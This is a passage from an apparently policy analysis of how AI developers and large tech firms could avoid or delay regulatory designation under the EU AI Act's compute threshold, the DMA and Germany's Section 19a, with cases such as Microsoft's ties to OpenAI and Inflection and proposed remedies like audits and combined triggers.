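| Training the smaller model | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |

The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, although the whole project used almost nine times the threshold. If the developer published the text, the total would fall to 3 × 10^24, but its competitors could use the text too. The Commission could respond that its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product it sells. A parent model that writes the training data for a commercial model might qualify, and would then be a systemic-risk model itself. The developer would reply that it had finished using the parent before there was any product.

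The third route uses the rule on modified models. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total, 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. But the second company added slightly less than a third of the original compute, so it does not normally become the provider, and the first company did not make the change. The modified model could therefore have no provider with the stricter duties. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative and could depart from it if the modification greatly changed what the model can do.

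Companies that modify ordinary models have little reason to game the one-third threshold because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those that cross it have to document only their own changes. The incentive is stronger when the original model is already in the stricter tier, because a company that crosses the threshold then takes on the duties for systemic risk.

A developer can also make another company the legal provider by clearly excluding the EU from the places where others may use its model. If another company then builds the model into a product sold there anyway, that company becomes the provider. Meta's licences for some Llama models withheld rights from companies based in the EU, but still allowed Europeans to use products containing those models. Meta blamed the EU's unpredictable regulation, and there is no sign that it was trying to make other companies liable.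 A major drawback of this approach is that the developer can't sell the model in the EU itself.

### Has anyone avoided the compute threshold?

There is no public evidence that a company has kept a model below 10^25 FLOP to escape the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, which suggests that companies are not avoiding it. But developers below the threshold do not report their training compute, so successful avoidance would probably stay hidden.

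Changes that look like avoidance can have other causes. DeepSeek said it used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model on which it built R1. By the Commission's formula, that is about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. DeepSeek had good reason to use less compute regardless of EU law, because US export rules limited the chips it could buy.

Those export rules provide a clear case of a company designing a product around a technical threshold. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which kept most of the computing performance of its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. This was lawful, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. A year later the US government dropped the data-speed test and adopted measures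 of performance that caught both chips. Customers could partly work around the slower data exchange, and reducing it cost Nvidia much less than losing the Chinese market would have. The government needed a different measure because a new limit on data speed would have invited another redesign.

### Gaming a test without a number

Section 19a and the DMA's qualitative route set no fixed threshold that a company can plan to stay below, so it has to influence the judgement itself or postpone its effects. The easiest method is argument. Under the German test for dominance, a company can describe its market so broadly that its share looks small. An AI company might tell investors that it leads the market for assistants while telling the Bundeskartellamt that it competes with every search engine. The authority can best counter this by asking for the company's investor presentations.

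A company can save money by delaying duties that have not yet begun. If a duty would cost €10 million a month, a €5 million lawsuit saves money once it delays the duty by more than two weeks, even if the company loses. This works poorly against a DMA designation because an appeal does not normally suspend the duties, as ByteDance found. Delay is more useful in Germany, where the status alone imposes no duties. A company there can offer changes, wait while the authority consults the company's customers, and then offer slightly better ones. Companies may do this in good faith, but it still delays the duties.

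ICLE describes the problem from the companies' side. It says the Commission relied on the iPad's ecosystem and importance to businesses to designate iPadOS below the thresholds, while the same factors may be too weak for a company above the thresholds to rebut designation. It contrasts this with Apple's iMessage, which the Commission chose not to designate because of its relatively low use and limited importance to businesses. The two decisions are compatible, since businesses can need one service more than another. But ICLE is right that companies cannot easily predict the result, which favors those that can afford more lawyers and economists.

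A company can also influence the evidence, because qualitative designation relies heavily on what business users tell the European Commission. In its April 2026 review, the Commission recorded that some respondents feared retaliation if their contribution became known. Even without a threat from an AI provider, a software firm that depends on its model might decide not to complain before a contract renewal. The provider could also discourage complaints by offering better terms to the firms most likely to make them.

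### Influence without ownership

Designation tests generally treat companies as one group only if one of them controls the others. A large company can therefore gain much of the benefit of controlling an AI developer without adding the developer's users, turnover or duties to its own. It can take a minority stake in the developer, supply its computing power, license its models and put them into its own products.

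Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is the main example of how a tie that falls short of control can keep one company's users from counting as another's. The Bundeskartellamt had no power to review the partnership as a merger, and Britain's CMA ended its inquiry without a review in March 2025. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but found that later changes had not given it control. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation. As long as that stake does not amount to control, ChatGPT's users do not count as Microsoft's under the DMA. Nor does Microsoft's German designation bind OpenAI, although the partnership was part of the evidence for that designation.

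Microsoft did not choose this structure to avoid designation, since it first invested in 2019, before the Commission proposed the DMA and Germany adopted Section 19a. But the structure has the same effect on a test whatever the motive, which is a weakness of rules that depend on purpose.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, another AI developer, went further. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's two co-founders and nearly all its staff, took a non-exclusive licence to its language model and made funding agreements with the company. LexBlog reports that the Bundeskartellamt called this a de facto takeover. The deal's value exceeded the €400 million threshold for review, but Inflection's chatbot had too few German users for the authority to have jurisdiction. Several member states also asked the European Commission to examine the deal, and it planned to do so, but they withdrew their requests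 after the EU's highest court limited such referrals. Britain had jurisdiction and cleared the deal.

A large company can thus absorb a developer before the developer has enough users to trigger a merger review or a designation. Andreas Mundt, the Bundeskartellamt's president, suggested lowering the German threshold to €300 million and counting a target's possible future activities, since only current ones count under the law. Counting future activities would do more to close the gap than a lower threshold, because the Inflection deal was expensive enough to qualify but Inflection had too few German users. Designated gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital companies, but this duty does not cover minority stakes without control.

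### The indicators without thresholds

Distribution integration, access to data and ecosystem dependency have no numerical thresholds to avoid, but companies would adapt if regulators introduced them. For example, regulators could measure the share of an assistant's phone functions that are closed to rivals. If an assistant uses 11 functions and rivals cannot use three of them, the closed share is 27%. The provider could add nine trivial functions, such as changing the assistant's colour, and open them all to rivals. The closed share would fall to 15%, but rivals still could not see the screen or act inside apps.

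Under the German test, a provider can reduce its measured access to data by promising not to train on some conversations, and could later change its terms. It can also share data in a form that helps hardly anyone, as Google did with its first search dataset. That case concerned compliance after designation, but it shows how much a company controls when only it can see the original data.

Dependency is harder to disguise because customers hold much of the evidence. A provider can still hide a price rise by retiring an old model and releasing a slightly better one at a higher price. It can also remove the most visible obstacle to leaving, such as a fee for moving data, and keep the technical ones.

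The table compares the tests and the indicators.

| Test or indicator | What a company can manipulate | Cost to the company | Who could detect it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA thresholds | The boundaries of a service and the number of business users | Low for a split, higher if it turns businesses away | The Commission, from internal records; businesses it removed | Article 13, or designation after an investigation |
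| DMA investigation | The evidence that business users give | Better terms for likely complainants, and legal fees | Businesses that can speak in confidence | Protected evidence and firm deadlines |
| Section 19a | Market definition, ownership of partners and the pace of a case | Legal fees and less control over partners | The Bundeskartellamt, from contracts and internal documents | Counting influence as well as ownership |
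| AI Act compute threshold | Where the compute goes and who counts as the provider | A weaker model or higher running costs | The AI Office, cloud providers and staff | Designation based on capabilities, and revised counting rules |
| User base | Who counts as a user | Almost nothing | A regulator with access to logs | Fixed definitions and checks on samples |
| Distribution integration | The list of functions, and contracts in place of ownership | Low | Developers of rival assistants | Extra weight for important functions; counting contracts |
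| Access to data | Promises about use, and the quality of shared data | Low | Almost nobody outside the company | Experiments under a regulator's supervision |
| Ecosystem dependency | Price rises presented as new models; visible exit fees | Moderate | Customers and services that route requests between models | Records of past migrations and customer surveys |

### Why the measures that resist gaming are slow

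A company can avoid a threshold only if it can work out in advance which side it will be on. User numbers are convenient for regulators because the method is published and the figures come from the company's own records, but this also makes them easy to game. Evidence about what customers do after a price rise or an outage is much harder to fake, because faking it would require thousands of other companies to behave differently. But the regulator has to wait for such an event, collect records from many firms and then explain the result to a court, and the company can dispute that explanation for years.

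Training compute is somewhat harder to game. Developers can calculate it in advance, but they usually have to accept a weaker model to reduce it. No measure of market power is both as convenient and as hard to game.

Audits make detection more likely, which matters more than the size of the fine. In the example at the start of the section, suppose the company risks a fine of €100 million and has a 20% chance of failure. Its expected gain from gaming is €110 million. Doubling the fine reduces that to €90 million, while doubling the chance of failure reduces it to €50 million, because a company that fails also has to take on the duties. The Digital Services Act requires audits only after a service has been designated on the basis of its user count. Auditing the counts of services that report more than, for example, 30 million users would be more useful and would affect only a few companies.

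Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions in its August 2026 requests and has opened a tool for whistleblowers. Staff who know what a training run used are probably the best source on a model that its developer never reported. Cloud providers are another, since they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. But the office's small evaluation unit could not audit every developer near the threshold.

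Several alternative triggers make avoidance harder because a company has to stay below all of them. If it has an even chance of avoiding each of three triggers, and the chances are independent, it has a one in eight chance of avoiding them all. More triggers also produce more false positives. If each one independently catches 5% of harmless companies, the three together catch about 14%. By contrast, a company escapes the DMA's presumption by missing either of its user thresholds, and the Commission can correct this only by opening an investigation. For the AI Act, Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models, although user numbers are not available before release.

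Anti-avoidance rules are easy to apply because they need no new measurements. Article 13 would be stronger if it were based on effects instead of purpose, for instance by combining all of a provider's apps that share accounts and a model. The three apps in the earlier example would then count as one service with 60 million users. Such a rule would also cover some companies whose products are separate, so they would need a way to prove that separation. The AI Act has no general rule against avoidance and relies on the Commission's broad definition of a model, which works well against a single developer but less well when two companies share the work.

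Only periodic revision can fix a measure that has stopped working, and the Nvidia case supports the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to be ready to replace the measure as well as the threshold. But revision also gives companies another way to avoid designation, because persuading legislators to move a threshold can be easier than getting below it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. They may still have been right, since experts such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision.

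The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If it raises the threshold, more capable models will fall below it, and the Commission will need those criteria to designate the dangerous ones. Raising the threshold before the criteria are ready would make it easier for the companies closest to the leaders to avoid designation.
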